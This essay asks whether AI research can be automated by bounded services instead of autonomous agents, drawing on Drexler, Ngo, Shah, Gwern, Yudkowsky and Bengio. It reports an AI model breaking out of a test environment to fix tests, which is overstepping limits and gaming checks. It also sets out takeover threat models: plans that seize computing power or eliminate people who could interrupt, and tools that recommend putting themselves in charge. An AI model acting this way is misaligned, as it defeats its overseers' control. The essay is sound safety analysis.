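# Can AI research be automated without autonomous agents?

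## What would it mean for automated AI research to be non-agentic?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI by proposing changes to a model or its training, writing the code, running the experiments and interpreting the results. Some of these systems are services, which perform a specified task within set limits of time and resources, deliver a result and stop. Others are agents, which choose and take a series of actions toward a goal and adjust them to what they observe. Automated AI research would be non-agentic if services performed every stage, with people or ordinary software connecting the stages. Whether that is possible depends on what the stages are and how one distinguishes a service from an agent.

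### One project from start to finish

One example of AI research is making a small language model train faster. A language model is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text split into pieces, called tokens, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Training means running the model over a large body of text and adjusting the parameters a little at each step to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct next token.

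Engineers compete publicly at this job in the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest described in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025). Entrants train a copy of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, until its loss on held-out text falls to 3.28. (That loss corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among about 27 equally likely tokens.) Everyone uses the same hardware, a machine with eight H100 processors, and only training time counts. Between June 2024 and May 2025, entrants cut that time from 45 minutes to under three. One of their inventions, a new rule for adjusting the parameters called Muon, later proved useful in training much larger models.

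An entry in such a contest goes through roughly these stages:

| Stage | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Earlier results, the literature, a sense of what matters | "Would a different adjustment rule reach the target sooner?" |
| Design an experiment | The question and a budget of computer time | A plan: what to change, what to hold fixed, what to compare |
| Write code | The plan and the current training program | A modified program |
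| Train | The program, the text, processor time | A trained model and a log of the run |
| Measure | The trained model and held-out text | A loss and a time |
| Interpret | The numbers, the log, the plan | A judgement: real gain, luck or bug |
| Choose again | That judgement and all the earlier ones | The next question, or a decision to stop |

Writing code, training and measuring are the easiest stages to hand to a bounded tool, since each has a definite input and an output that someone can check. Ordinary software already handles the training run and the measurement. The stages in the top and bottom rows of the table are harder to hand over because they draw on the whole history of the project and nobody can check their output immediately. The stages also don't always run in the table's order. An engineer who decides at the interpretation stage that a setting was wrong goes back to the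 design, and may do so ten times before the question changes.

The evaluator is the program, model or person that scores a candidate. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, compares these three kinds. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can reject a good answer that takes an unexpected form. A language model handles open-ended work better but needs to be calibrated against human judges, who are slow and expensive. The speedrun uses a clock and a loss threshold, which is about as simple as an evaluator can be. Scoring the question in the top row is much harder, because its value becomes clear only after the other stages have run.

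A harness is the ordinary software around a model. According to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a language model alone "answers one prompt and stops". The model keeps no memory between calls, and it can request that code be run but cannot run it. The harness runs the code and controls what text the model sees and whether the model is called again. The same model can therefore be used in a service or an agent, and much of the difference between the two is in the harness.

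### Agency as a matter of degree

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI's covers "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's requires that language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Hugging Face gives the community's shorthand definition, a model plus a harness.

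The definition of "agent" can settle the question without any evidence. If any model in a working harness is an agent, then research can't be automated without agents, because even a simple loop that tries changes and keeps the best one counts. If an agent must set its own ultimate goals free of human control, hardly any research system is one, and the answer is trivially yes. This ambiguity affects how existing systems are classified. Zhao and colleagues use the name "research agent" for a language model combined with a search program that follows fixed rules. The same search program looks more like a workflow under Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, which defines a workflow as a system in which "predefined code paths" direct the model.

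*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree and identifies four features that tend to increase it, particularly in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can achieve a goal people give it without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without human intervention. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if it were designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time to reach a goal, or makes predictions over a long horizon.

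Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the references and writes the notes. A more agentic system takes only the topic and does the rest, so the person no longer decides which papers are relevant. They also distinguish agency from autonomy. A factory robot may run for months with no operator, but they call it autonomous and not an agent because it works only within the factory and affects only the product it is making.

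In AI research, a system can easily have some of the four features without the others. A classical tuning program, which tries out combinations of settings and keeps the best, is strongly goal-directed, but it can change only the settings its designers have listed. A chat model that proposes a new training method has plenty of freedom in how it approaches the task, but its proposal has no effect until an engineer runs the code. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) draws the same contrast for harms, describing chatbots as often causing harm through people who act on their output, whereas agentic systems can cause it directly.

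Later papers also treat agency as a matter of degree, but they use different scales. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) ranks systems by how much input they need from the user and how much of the control code developers write. As both decrease, the system determines more of its own operation. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades autonomy, efficacy, generality and goal complexity. Its scale for goal complexity runs from systems that pursue a single goal directly, through systems that must break goals into parts and order them, to systems that generate their own goals. The top of this scale matters for research because a system told to "find something worth improving" has to choose its own goal, unlike one told to "get this loss below 3.28".

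### Four arrangements for one job

Most systems for automating research fit one of four arrangements or combine them. The arrangements differ in who picks the next step and what carries over from one step to the next.

| Arrangement | What picks the next step | What carries over | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer service | A person | Nothing | After one answer |
| Search loop | A fixed rule in the harness | Candidates and their scores | When the budget runs out |
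| Task-bounded agent | The model, within one task | Nothing, once the task ends | When the task is done or a limit cuts it off |
| Persistent research agent | The model, from task to task | Its own history in the project | When it or a person ends the project |

If the engineer uses a single-answer service for the speed-up job, she does most of the research herself. She pastes in the training program, asks for a faster version and gets one back. She runs it, finds that it crashes or saves only four seconds, and decides what to ask next. The service may have supplied the clever idea, but she keeps track of the project in her head and her notes.

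In a search loop, the harness takes over the researcher's part of the cycle. Zhao and colleagues built one for the speedrun. It starts from the existing record-holder's program and has a model write a few modified versions, which the harness runs and times. In one variant, each later step has a one-half probability of picking a failed version for the model to debug; otherwise it picks the fastest version so far and has the model change it further. The loop drops a broken version after five attempts. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which its makers call a coding agent, is a more elaborate search loop. Judged by Chan and colleagues' features, such a loop is strongly goal-directed and no person approves each run, but its planning is shallow. It selects versions using their current scores and never postpones a promising one to do something else first.

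A task-bounded agent gets the same program, a set of tools, a time limit and the instruction to make training faster. It chooses its own steps, such as reading the code, measuring where the time goes, noticing that the processors sit idle while data loads, fixing that, testing the fix and trying something else. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran a coding agent this way for two days. According to Fortune (2026), it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together gave an 11% speed-up when Karpathy applied them to a somewhat larger model. One could argue that two days of unbroken work is too long for the agent to count as task-bounded. But Karpathy had chosen the problem, and the agent never had to decide whether faster training was worth two days of work.

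A persistent research agent would have to decide what to work on next. Its brief might be "make training cheaper", with no end date. After a week it might judge that the easy gains in speed were gone, turn to memory use, and later return to speed with an idea from that work. It would use its record of what failed, and why, to help choose what to try a month later.

*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested several research systems on versions of the same task. Each system started with a program that took 600 seconds of training to reach a set quality, and had 100 experiments to reduce that time. A classical tuning program without a language model reduced it to 510 seconds. With Claude Opus 5, a team of cooperating agents reached 240 seconds, and a simple sequential search, which keeps one best program and tries one change at a time, reached 210. The ranking was different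 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with which an evolutionary method that works on a population of candidates reached 240 seconds, the sequential search 330, and the team 420.

The test checked quality only every 30 seconds, so results of 210 and 240 seconds are just one check apart. The tuning program could vary only settings from a fixed list, while the others could rewrite the code, which probably explains more of the gap than agency does. The results do undermine the assumption that a more elaborate team of agents must beat a simple search. They are weak evidence about persistent agents, because Chen and colleagues, not the agents, set the goal and supplied the evaluator.

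Elsewhere in the same work, people filled the bottom row too. Chen and colleagues took a program that an earlier search had made small and started a new search from it, this time to reduce computation. The new search cut the computation per token by a further third and kept the savings in size. They also collected ideas from many searches into a library, and a new search that drew on it found a better model for the same amount of training computation. The searches did the engineering, but the researchers decided to change the target and to pool results from separate projects. A persistent research agent would take over those decisions.

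### Parts, wholes and the people around them

When people argue about whether a research system "is an agent", they often mix up three questions: whether its components are agents, whether the whole system behaves like one, and whether people still choose the goals.

A system can score higher on long-term planning than any of the model sessions inside it, as the sequential search in Chen and colleagues' test shows. In every round, one session studies the code and the past experiments and proposes a change, another writes it, and another reviews the outcome. Each session starts without memory of earlier rounds and ends when its task is done. Only saved files and a controller that keeps the rounds going provide continuity. Yet over 100 experiments, the system as a whole pursues a shorter training time, taking account of its failures and building on its successes.

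Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the philosophical notion of group agency is used for ant colonies and corporate boards, which can act as coherent agents although they consist of individuals. They also observe that the same model can have a very different agentic profile depending on its tools and surroundings. Inspecting a system's components therefore cannot establish that the system is non-agentic. Eric Drexler proposes that many bounded services could improve AI with no agent in charge, and his claim has to hold for the whole arrangement, not just for each service in it.

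The reverse is just as common. A laboratory might use a hundred coding agents, each of which plans and acts freely for an afternoon on a problem that a researcher has assigned. Every component is an agent by almost any definition, but only the researchers are pursuing a research programme.

Under any of these arrangements, people can choose the goals themselves or leave that choice to the system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. It defines levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. For example, a very capable persistent agent could be required to wait for approval before each new project, while a crude search loop could run all month without supervision.

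People can also specify the goal in more or less detail. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a scope, sometimes one topic and sometimes a whole field, with the standing instruction to "make real, correct, useful progress, and do not stop". They supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. People chose the scope, and the agents chose nearly everything within it. In Chen and colleagues' test, people also chose the exact quantity to improve.

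Researchers can gradually lose control over goals without deliberately giving it up. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that fully reviewing those few weeks' output would take them months. A researcher who approves the next direction without having understood the last results still formally makes the choice, but it is a much less informed choice than it used to be.

### Why the boundary matters for timing

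A tool-only period is one in which AI systems do a substantial part of AI research and none of them is a persistent research agent. Such a period is attractive because bounded work has natural stopping points. When a service delivers its result, someone can inspect it and decide not to go on, and no system has a plan of its own that continues past that point. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue more generally that a system can only become more autonomous if outside direction becomes less frequent or weaker.

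How long the tool-only period could last depends on the top and bottom rows of the table of stages. Suppose that bounded tools can do everything except choose questions, and that choosing takes a person one day in a ten-day cycle. Automating the other nine days speeds the work up at most tenfold, because the person's day still remains. If a bounded tool can also do the choosing, developers can stay in the tool-only period for as long as they want. If only an agent with a long history in the project can choose well, the pressure to build one grows as the other stages speed up. Persistent agents might also be unnecessary but somewhat faster. The length of the period would then depend on how large that advantage was and whether competing developers would forgo it.

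It is hard to say when the non-agentic period ends, because a system can be agentic even if none of its parts are. A developer that runs only short, bounded sessions could end the period without building a new kind of model, by letting the notes from one session set the question for the next.

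## How could services improve AI without an agent in charge?

The most detailed proposal for running AI research without persistent agents is Comprehensive AI Services, a model of advanced AI in which a large collection of bounded services, some of which build new services, can do any task that a general-purpose agent could do. Drexler (2019) offered this model in *Reframing Superintelligence* as an alternative to a picture then common in AI safety, in which a machine that designs machines better than people can builds a still better one, and an "intelligence explosion" follows. That idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s, and writers on AI risk usually imagined it as a single agent that kept rewriting itself. Drexler agrees that advances in AI could lead to further advances, but he denies that this requires such an agent.

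### The argument from tasks

Drexler begins by arguing that if advances in AI will let machines take over all human tasks bit by bit, they will also let machines take over the parts of AI research that people still do, because those are human tasks. He adopts the premise as a hypothesis and doesn't try to prove it, since anyone worried about superhuman AI already accepts something like it.

The syllogism applies equally to one enormous agent and a thousand small tools, since either could take over the tasks. The case for tools also depends on how the work divides. Drexler describes developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips as "loosely coupled" tasks, none of which requires competence at everything, so developers can automate one without waiting for the rest. His examples from 2017 include programs that tuned training settings,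 discovered new rules for adjusting a network's parameters and found better network designs. People still had to define what each program searched through, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come".

Drexler next treats building a service as a service itself. When someone asks for a new tool, one system interprets the request, others suggest designs, build the tool and test it, and others monitor it in use and upgrade it. Each of these jobs has an endpoint. If the collection can produce a service for any new task, it is general for practical purposes, even though no single system in it is. In his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler explained that he says "comprehensive" where others say "general" because people take "artificial general intelligence" to mean an agent.

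Improvement becomes recursive when the new service is a tool for developing AI. For example, a better search program finds a better network design, and a coding model with that design helps write the next search program. Services in the same collection develop one another, so the regress of services that develop services is "loopy, not infinite".

### Improving a technology without improving a self

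Drexler calls this process recursive technology improvement, as opposed to self-improvement. One stable system builds another, and developers test the new one before it replaces anything. A self-improving system instead changes its own workings and keeps running in its changed form. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, compares recursive technology improvement to the way science gives us better tools for doing better science.

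The distinction relies on the fact that an AI system can stop learning when its training ends and keep performing as fixed software. People learn by doing their jobs, so skill and learning are hard to separate in them. In Drexler's example, a fleet of self-driving cars sends its experience to a central training system and later receives an upgrade. With N cars, the fleet gathers a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time, and the training cost per car also falls to 1/N. A car that updated itself using only its own driving experience would learn more slowly, and nobody could test the new version before it drove.

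The cars are agents, and the model allows for them. Drexler said in the talk that "agents are not central, they are products". People will want systems that act in the world, and a collection of services can build them. He claims that the machinery that builds them doesn't need an agent inside it. A single agent in charge of AI development would still have to do all the designing, testing and comparing, and that work would be harder to inspect.

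In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler describes the process as already under way. For every new family of models, researchers once worked out by hand the formulas that determine how training should adjust each parameter. Software such as Theano automated that mathematics and opened the field to many more people. Better tuning methods now often need a tenth or less of the computation required to try every combination on a grid. He argues that removing a single bottleneck brings only a modest gain, while removing all of them would bring a revolution.

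These examples support the claim that AI tools can speed up AI research with no agent in charge. They are weaker evidence for full automation because, as Drexler acknowledges, the feedback in them passes through people. In *Book Review* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander took the model to mean that human researchers would still apply the tools' insights, and wrote that automating every part of AI research would be "a weird idiosyncratic project". Such a project now looks less weird, since the systems in the test by Chen and colleagues did everything between the choice of goal and the final result.

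### A pipeline for faster training

Drexler's worked example is a system for engineering design. A conversational interface helps turn a client's wishes into a specification, a core program generates candidate designs and scores them in simulation, and a library stores the results for later use. The same structure fits the task of making a small language model train faster. The budgets below are invented for illustration.

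| Role | Receives | Budget | Delivers before it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | The current training program, past results, the target loss | One hour of model time | Twenty possible changes, each with a predicted saving |
| Implementer | One proposal and the program | Two hours | A modified program, or a report that it failed |
| Tester | The modified program | Ten training runs from different random starting points | Ten times and ten losses |
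| Critic | The proposal, the new code, the test results | One hour | A list of objections |
| Human chooser | The surviving candidates, with costs and risks | One morning | A decision to adopt, reject or ask for more |

Ordinary software passes outputs between the services. Suppose the proposer suggests processing shorter passages of text early in training, the implementer writes the change, and the tester measures an average saving of eight seconds. The critic then finds that the modified program also trains on some of the held-out text, so its low loss is meaningless. The software sends the proposal back or drops it. The critic's task ends when it outputs its list of objections, whatever happens to the proposal. Developers can run several critics independently and check how often their objections are correct.

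A proposer could still learn to oversell. Suppose the chooser adopts a proposal with probability p, and the proposal has value V if adopted and none otherwise. Training the proposer to maximise the expected value, pV, rewards it for raising p, which it can do by persuasion. Drexler's remedy is to score advice only on V, its value if followed, so that persuasion does not raise the score. This works well here because the tester can measure V before anyone chooses. It is harder to apply to a proposed research direction, whose value may take months to appear and will go unmeasured if the chooser rejects it. Drexler also warns that competition between developers may favour appealing advice over good advice.

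Once the chooser adopts a change, a separate project can use the faster program to train the next proposer. People compare the old and new proposers on the same problems and keep the better one. The old proposer has no part in that decision, and neither version modifies itself.

The human chooser now limits how fast the whole cycle can run. Drexler responds by distinguishing three kinds of human involvement. Participation means acting inside the research loop, where a person can delay it. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results from outside the loop. Monitoring means watching what the system does and produces so that people can step in if something looks dangerous. He argues that in basic research, people could give up participation and keep guidance and monitoring without slowing the work.

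That removes the delay, but something inside the loop must then make the chooser's day-to-day decisions. A fixed rule is enough for "adopt the change if training is faster". Deciding whether to switch from improving speed to improving memory use takes more judgement. Drexler would give such decisions to components that manage research and learn from human feedback how to allocate resources. Much of the criticism of his model concerns whether components like these can stay bounded.

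### Would one integrated system do better?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed the model with Drexler at length, sums up his objections as a dilemma. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo bases the second half partly on his own experience of writing the critique. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, drawn from conversations, essays and wide background knowledge, and he revised it as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the essay. He accepts that an advanced system may have parts, but he expects a system to be uncompetitive if people must specify, or even understand, what each part does and how the parts communicate. Without that requirement, he notes, we could call each lobe of the human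 brain a "service", but we could learn nothing about safety from the label. He adds that people use mostly the same mental faculties for very different tasks, so it may be more efficient to build those faculties once, in one system that picks up new tasks quickly.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a similar argument from the history of machine learning. Computer vision and language processing improved greatly through end-to-end training, in which developers train one network to go from raw input to final output instead of assembling a system from separately designed parts. Shah expected services to come first, because structured systems need less data and computing power, and integrated systems to then replace them task by task. Two years later he said that assembled systems handle the most complex tasks at any given time, and that as single trained systems take over those tasks,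 people find harder ones for assembled systems. He expected this to continue until AI was slightly beyond human level. If he is right, research should be among the last kinds of work that single trained systems take over.

Drexler replies first that end-to-end training needs a single task with a definite end, while a general system has thousands of tasks. A network trained only on roads will rarely see a child chase a ball, which is common on playgrounds, so a driving system does better if it can draw on a model of human behaviour trained elsewhere. He also replies that calling an agent "integrated" doesn't explain how its abilities work together. Whatever mechanism connects them could also connect services. Services could exchange numerical codes instead of text, or developers could jointly train two that often work together.

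Shah answered that letting services communicate in codes people can't read gives up much of what made services attractive, because it becomes harder to tell what information each one has or to notice when one does something it shouldn't. This seems right, so developers may have to balance performance against the ability to inspect what services send each other.

Experience since 2019 suggests that Drexler's critics were right to expect general-purpose components, and that he was right that services could still be given specific tasks. He doubted that anyone would gain much by training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks, yet large language models now converse, write code and review experiments. In the sequential search that Chen and colleagues tested, one model filled every role, but each session had a single assignment. Drexler had always allowed a service to have broad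 knowledge, as in his standard example of a translation system that draws on chemistry and history but only translates. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years*, which restates his position after the arrival of large language models, describes superintelligent systems as potentially "compositions of AI systems", and his essay on recursive improvement adds that "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool".

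The services model still works with general language models as components, but one of its safety arguments is weaker. In 2019 Drexler argued that strong optimisation for a task strips out other abilities, much as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. Components built this way would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". A general language model in the critic's role keeps all its other abilities. Its limits come from its instructions, its training and the harness, and developers have to make sure those limits hold.

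### Who coordinates the services?

Even if every service is bounded, someone has to combine them for new jobs. Ngo argues that a system able to do this for arbitrary tasks would need to understand the world broadly, plan very well and possibly run for very long periods, so that it could carry out and monitor complex plans. If this system had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

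Drexler replies that "the task of coordinating tool use is itself a task". In *Reframing Superintelligence* he lists its parts, such as consulting users, selecting and configuring systems, supplying resources and checking quality, and says that each is naturally limited in scope and time. He also sketches a way to match tasks to services without a central planner. Software would represent tasks and services as points in a space where similar ones lie close together. It would then send each task to the nearest suitable service or, if none exists, to a service that develops new ones.

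Matching finds a system that can do a given task, but in research it is often harder to decide which task is worth doing. A bounded coordinator could decide this once a week by reading the project's records and dividing the next week's computing budget between lines of work. It would then stop, and a fresh copy would do the same a week later. No copy would plan beyond its week, but the series of copies might still follow a longer plan through the records.

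Ngo anticipated that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services, and said that the real disagreement would then be about how competitive the divided version is. Shah partly sided with Drexler, asking where the long-term optimisation would come from if someone simply connected bounded services. In the weekly arrangement, it could come from the stored plan and repeated selection for one distant target. Whether that happens depends on what the records contain and how much each new coordinator defers to them.

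### When the collection acts as an agent

Drexler uses decision theory to argue against treating a collection of services as one agent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. A group of such agents need not meet those conditions. There is no standard way to add up their utilities, and they may work against one another, as a proposer and a critic do. A client can also consult one member and then its rival, which is impossible with a single agent.

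The theorem does not establish how any particular collection of services will behave. A hundred services that all work to lower one number may act much more like a single agent than a market of rival advisers does. Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents" and asks for research into when linked services develop unintended agent-like behaviour. He is more worried about people who build agent-like systems on purpose, for example to make as much money as possible.

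Commercial pressure could produce the same result gradually. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can't improve on the strategy one AI system recommends or the way another carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, and the separate systems merge into one that might have a goal as open-ended as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

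Drexler nevertheless expects people to keep making the strategic decisions. He argues that a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, and a person can choose among them quickly. Speed matters most in tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile, while strategy usually allows time for thought. Shah also thought that human review need not slow things much, since AI advisers would do most of the thinking. For AI research, the delay depends on how often people review the work. A morning's review once a month would cause little delay, but the same review after every experiment would hold up the whole pipeline, and a developer racing its competitors would be tempted to drop it.

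Some readers who find the model plausible still doubt that developers will stop at services. In *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022), the blogger Peter McCluskey writes that Drexler convinced him that human-level, tool-like services are likely to arrive well before general systems with broader goals. But he also sympathises with the view that developers will want quite agent-like systems at about the same time. An agent might appeal to them because they wouldn't have to specify every task.

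Drexler's later writing makes some allowance for this. In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, an essay from November 2025, he still traces the expectation of a single, unified agent to our experience of biological minds. But in a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he grants that dangerous superintelligent agents "could emerge with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". He says there that he aims to widen the range of designs people consider to include "open agencies rather than unitary agents". *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* addresses the prediction that today's many systems will collapse into one powerful agent. Drexler answers that people are working hard to prevent this and that their effort is "probably adequate".

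## Does good research require a system that pursues goals?

Drexler's model works only if bounded services can do every part of research well. Some writers on AI doubt that they can, arguing that learning efficiently, or solving a hard problem at all, involves pursuing goals, so a system without agency will be a worse researcher. A group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio disagrees, and has designed a system that would explain the world and propose experiments without preferring any outcome.

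### Choosing what to learn from

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argues against a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky's model for advanced AI was Google Maps, which calculates which route scores best and displays it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the route. Karnofsky thought that AI could just display its results and still be extraordinarily useful.

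Gwern objects on economic grounds that people want results, not advice, and that a person who approves every step slows the work down. That person may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people and chess programs play as teams, human judgement at first won games, but from about 2007 more and more games were decided by human mistakes. The argument assumes that people stay slower than machines, that human checks lose value as the machines improve, and that anyone who keeps those checks loses out to competitors.

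The other objection is that a system learns more from the same resources if it can choose its data and computations, because some are much more useful than others. Choosing is a kind of action, so Gwern concludes that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as more useful, and finds examples at every level of machine learning. A network can focus on part of its input or use more computation on a hard case. A training program can pick the examples the network will learn most from, and a design program can search for better networks.

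A simple example is finding the point between 0 and 1 where the correct label switches from "no" to "yes". A learner given labels at random points needs roughly 1/ε of them to locate the switch to within ε. A learner that chooses which points get labeled can halve the remaining interval each time by picking its midpoint, so it needs about log₂(1/ε). For ε = 0.001, that is about 10 labels instead of about 1,000. In harder problems, passive data may contain no successes to learn from, as in Gwern's example of a robot arm that moves at random and never grips anything.

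Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless and a long enough horizon for exploration to be worthwhile. Even then, the proof compares the best possible systems. It doesn't establish that training would find the better agent, or that the difference would be large.

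The midpoint rule also shows that a system can choose its data without pursuing goals in the sense that matters for research. A few lines of code can apply the rule, choosing each query based on the last answer and then stopping. Gwern's idea of agency includes such code, and the essay even classes Google Maps as an agent because Google keeps adjusting it to increase its use. The essay compares agents with "tools" that make their best guess from a fixed dataset. By that standard a search loop is already an agent, so the argument favours search loops over single-answer services but does little to show whether persistent research agents beat search loops.

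One of Gwern's cases is relevant to longer horizons, however. YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a user would watch next with one that accounted for how each recommendation affected later viewing. The new system's lead author called the change the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. Research is similar because one experiment changes which experiments are worth running next, although viewing figures give far quicker feedback than a research programme does.

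### Searching for a plan that works

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, start from what it takes to solve a hard problem. In written conversations that Soares moderated in 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could be much more intelligent than people and much less agentic. Yudkowsky described hard problems as searches. One function gives the result of each of many possible inputs, another function scores the result, and the solver, whether or not it is called a tool, has to find an input that scores highly. In the task of speeding up training, the inputs are changes to the program, the results are what happens when it runs, and the score is the time saved.

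Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any one of his replies as his main argument. One line of reasoning in the dialogue and related writing goes as follows:

1. Solving a new and hard problem means finding, among a vast number of possible plans, one that leads to a chosen outcome.
2. Training that makes a system good at this in one field gives it methods that also work in others.
3. For difficult outcomes in the real world, many of the plans that work involve gaining resources or removing whatever might interfere.
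4. A system that can solve hard research problems can therefore find dangerous plans too, and its search will sometimes arrive at them unless something rules them out.

For the second step, Yudkowsky's comparison is that nobody could train a system to drive red cars well without also giving it nearly everything it needs to drive blue ones. For the third, Gwern quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined software that plans its own search for a solution. The software might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it.

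Ngo objected to the second step. He imagined an AI trained only to prove theorems, and expected it to far surpass people without acquiring goals about the world. He pointed out that evolution shaped humans to survive and compete but hardly to do science, so human ambition may reflect that history more than intelligence itself. In a separate piece, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he began by observing that AI had met several "grand challenges", such as chess, with far less generality than people had expected.

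Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will overestimate how easily a developer can get one without the other. He allowed that a system with a huge store of shallow patterns and a very deep search might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach, so even spectacular success in mathematics would not refute him. He doubted that the same approach would work for AI safety, which he thought would require a system to reason about AI code and human psychology.

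Yudkowsky's warning about bias is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how much the abilities overlap. The success of general language models supports his view that skills transfer widely. But his car comparison is about what a system can do, and he himself described the possible aim of building one that can drive blue cars but refuses to. By the same reasoning, a system that is good at AI research could probably plan a seizure of computing power, but that doesn't establish whether it would try.

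*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website for a later book by Yudkowsky and Soares, states that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of a test environment to fix broken tests. This is evidence that the model was resourceful in unwelcome ways within one assigned task, but it is weaker evidence of a goal that lasts beyond the task. Whether reward-based training produces such goals is an empirical question.

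The argument from planning applies even if the AI never acts. A speaker in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* attributes the problem to "the actual raw difficulty of the search", so it also arises with an oracle, a system that only answers questions. People who carry out an oracle's plan may not notice a harmful step in it. *Tools want to become agents* gives a milder version of the argument. The best plan makes good use of every available resource, including the AI. If a manager asks a very capable tool for the best way to make training cheaper, it may correctly recommend putting itself in charge of the project.

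### A scientist with no stake in the answer

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Scientist AI, which is meant to understand the world without having preferences about it. The system has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain a body of observations and gives each a probability. An inference machine then uses those theories to estimate the probability of any proposed answer to a question. It keeps no memory of earlier questions.

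The Scientist AI proposal treats agency as a combination of intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. It defines a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns to report the probabilities its data support is not goal-directed, but it becomes so if its designers give double weight to errors on one class. Scientist AI is meant to have great intelligence, few affordances and no goals, since it outputs only probabilities and each well-posed question has a single correct probability.

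Science needs experiments as well as predictions. Bengio and his co-authors describe a cycle in which the system weighs competing theories and proposes an experiment, people perform or simulate it, and the result becomes part of the data. Bengio's group proposes choosing experiments by how much each is likely to reveal.

### Measuring what an experiment would reveal

Expected information gain is the average amount by which an experiment reduces uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the hypotheses and p is the probability of each. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of one bit, and certainty has an entropy of zero. For an experiment e with possible outcomes y,

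expected information gain = H(before) − Σ p(y) × H(after seeing y).

Suppose a new rule for adjusting parameters makes a small language model reach its target loss sooner. One hypothesis, D, is that the rule finds better directions for moving the parameters. The other, S, is that it merely takes larger steps, which the old rule could also do. Before any experiment, each hypothesis has a probability of one half. The probabilities in this example are invented.

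| Experiment | Outcome to look for | Probability if D is true | Probability if S is true | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the rules on a larger model | The new rule still wins | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.035 bits |
| Give the old rule larger steps | The old rule catches up | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.531 bits |

In the larger-steps experiment, the old rule has an even chance of catching up, since ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.5. If it catches up, Bayes' rule raises the probability of S to 0.9, and if it doesn't, the probability of D rises to 0.9. Either way, 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain, so the gain is 0.531 bits. The larger-model experiment changes the probabilities much less. The new rule wins with probability 0.7, which raises D only to 0.57, and loses with probability 0.3, which lowers D to 0.33. On average, 0.965 bits remain.

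The larger-steps experiment reveals about fifteen times as much, and calculating this required only a starting probability for each hypothesis and four predictions. A program could print the name of the better experiment and stop, without running the experiment, receiving the result or having a preference about which hypothesis was true.

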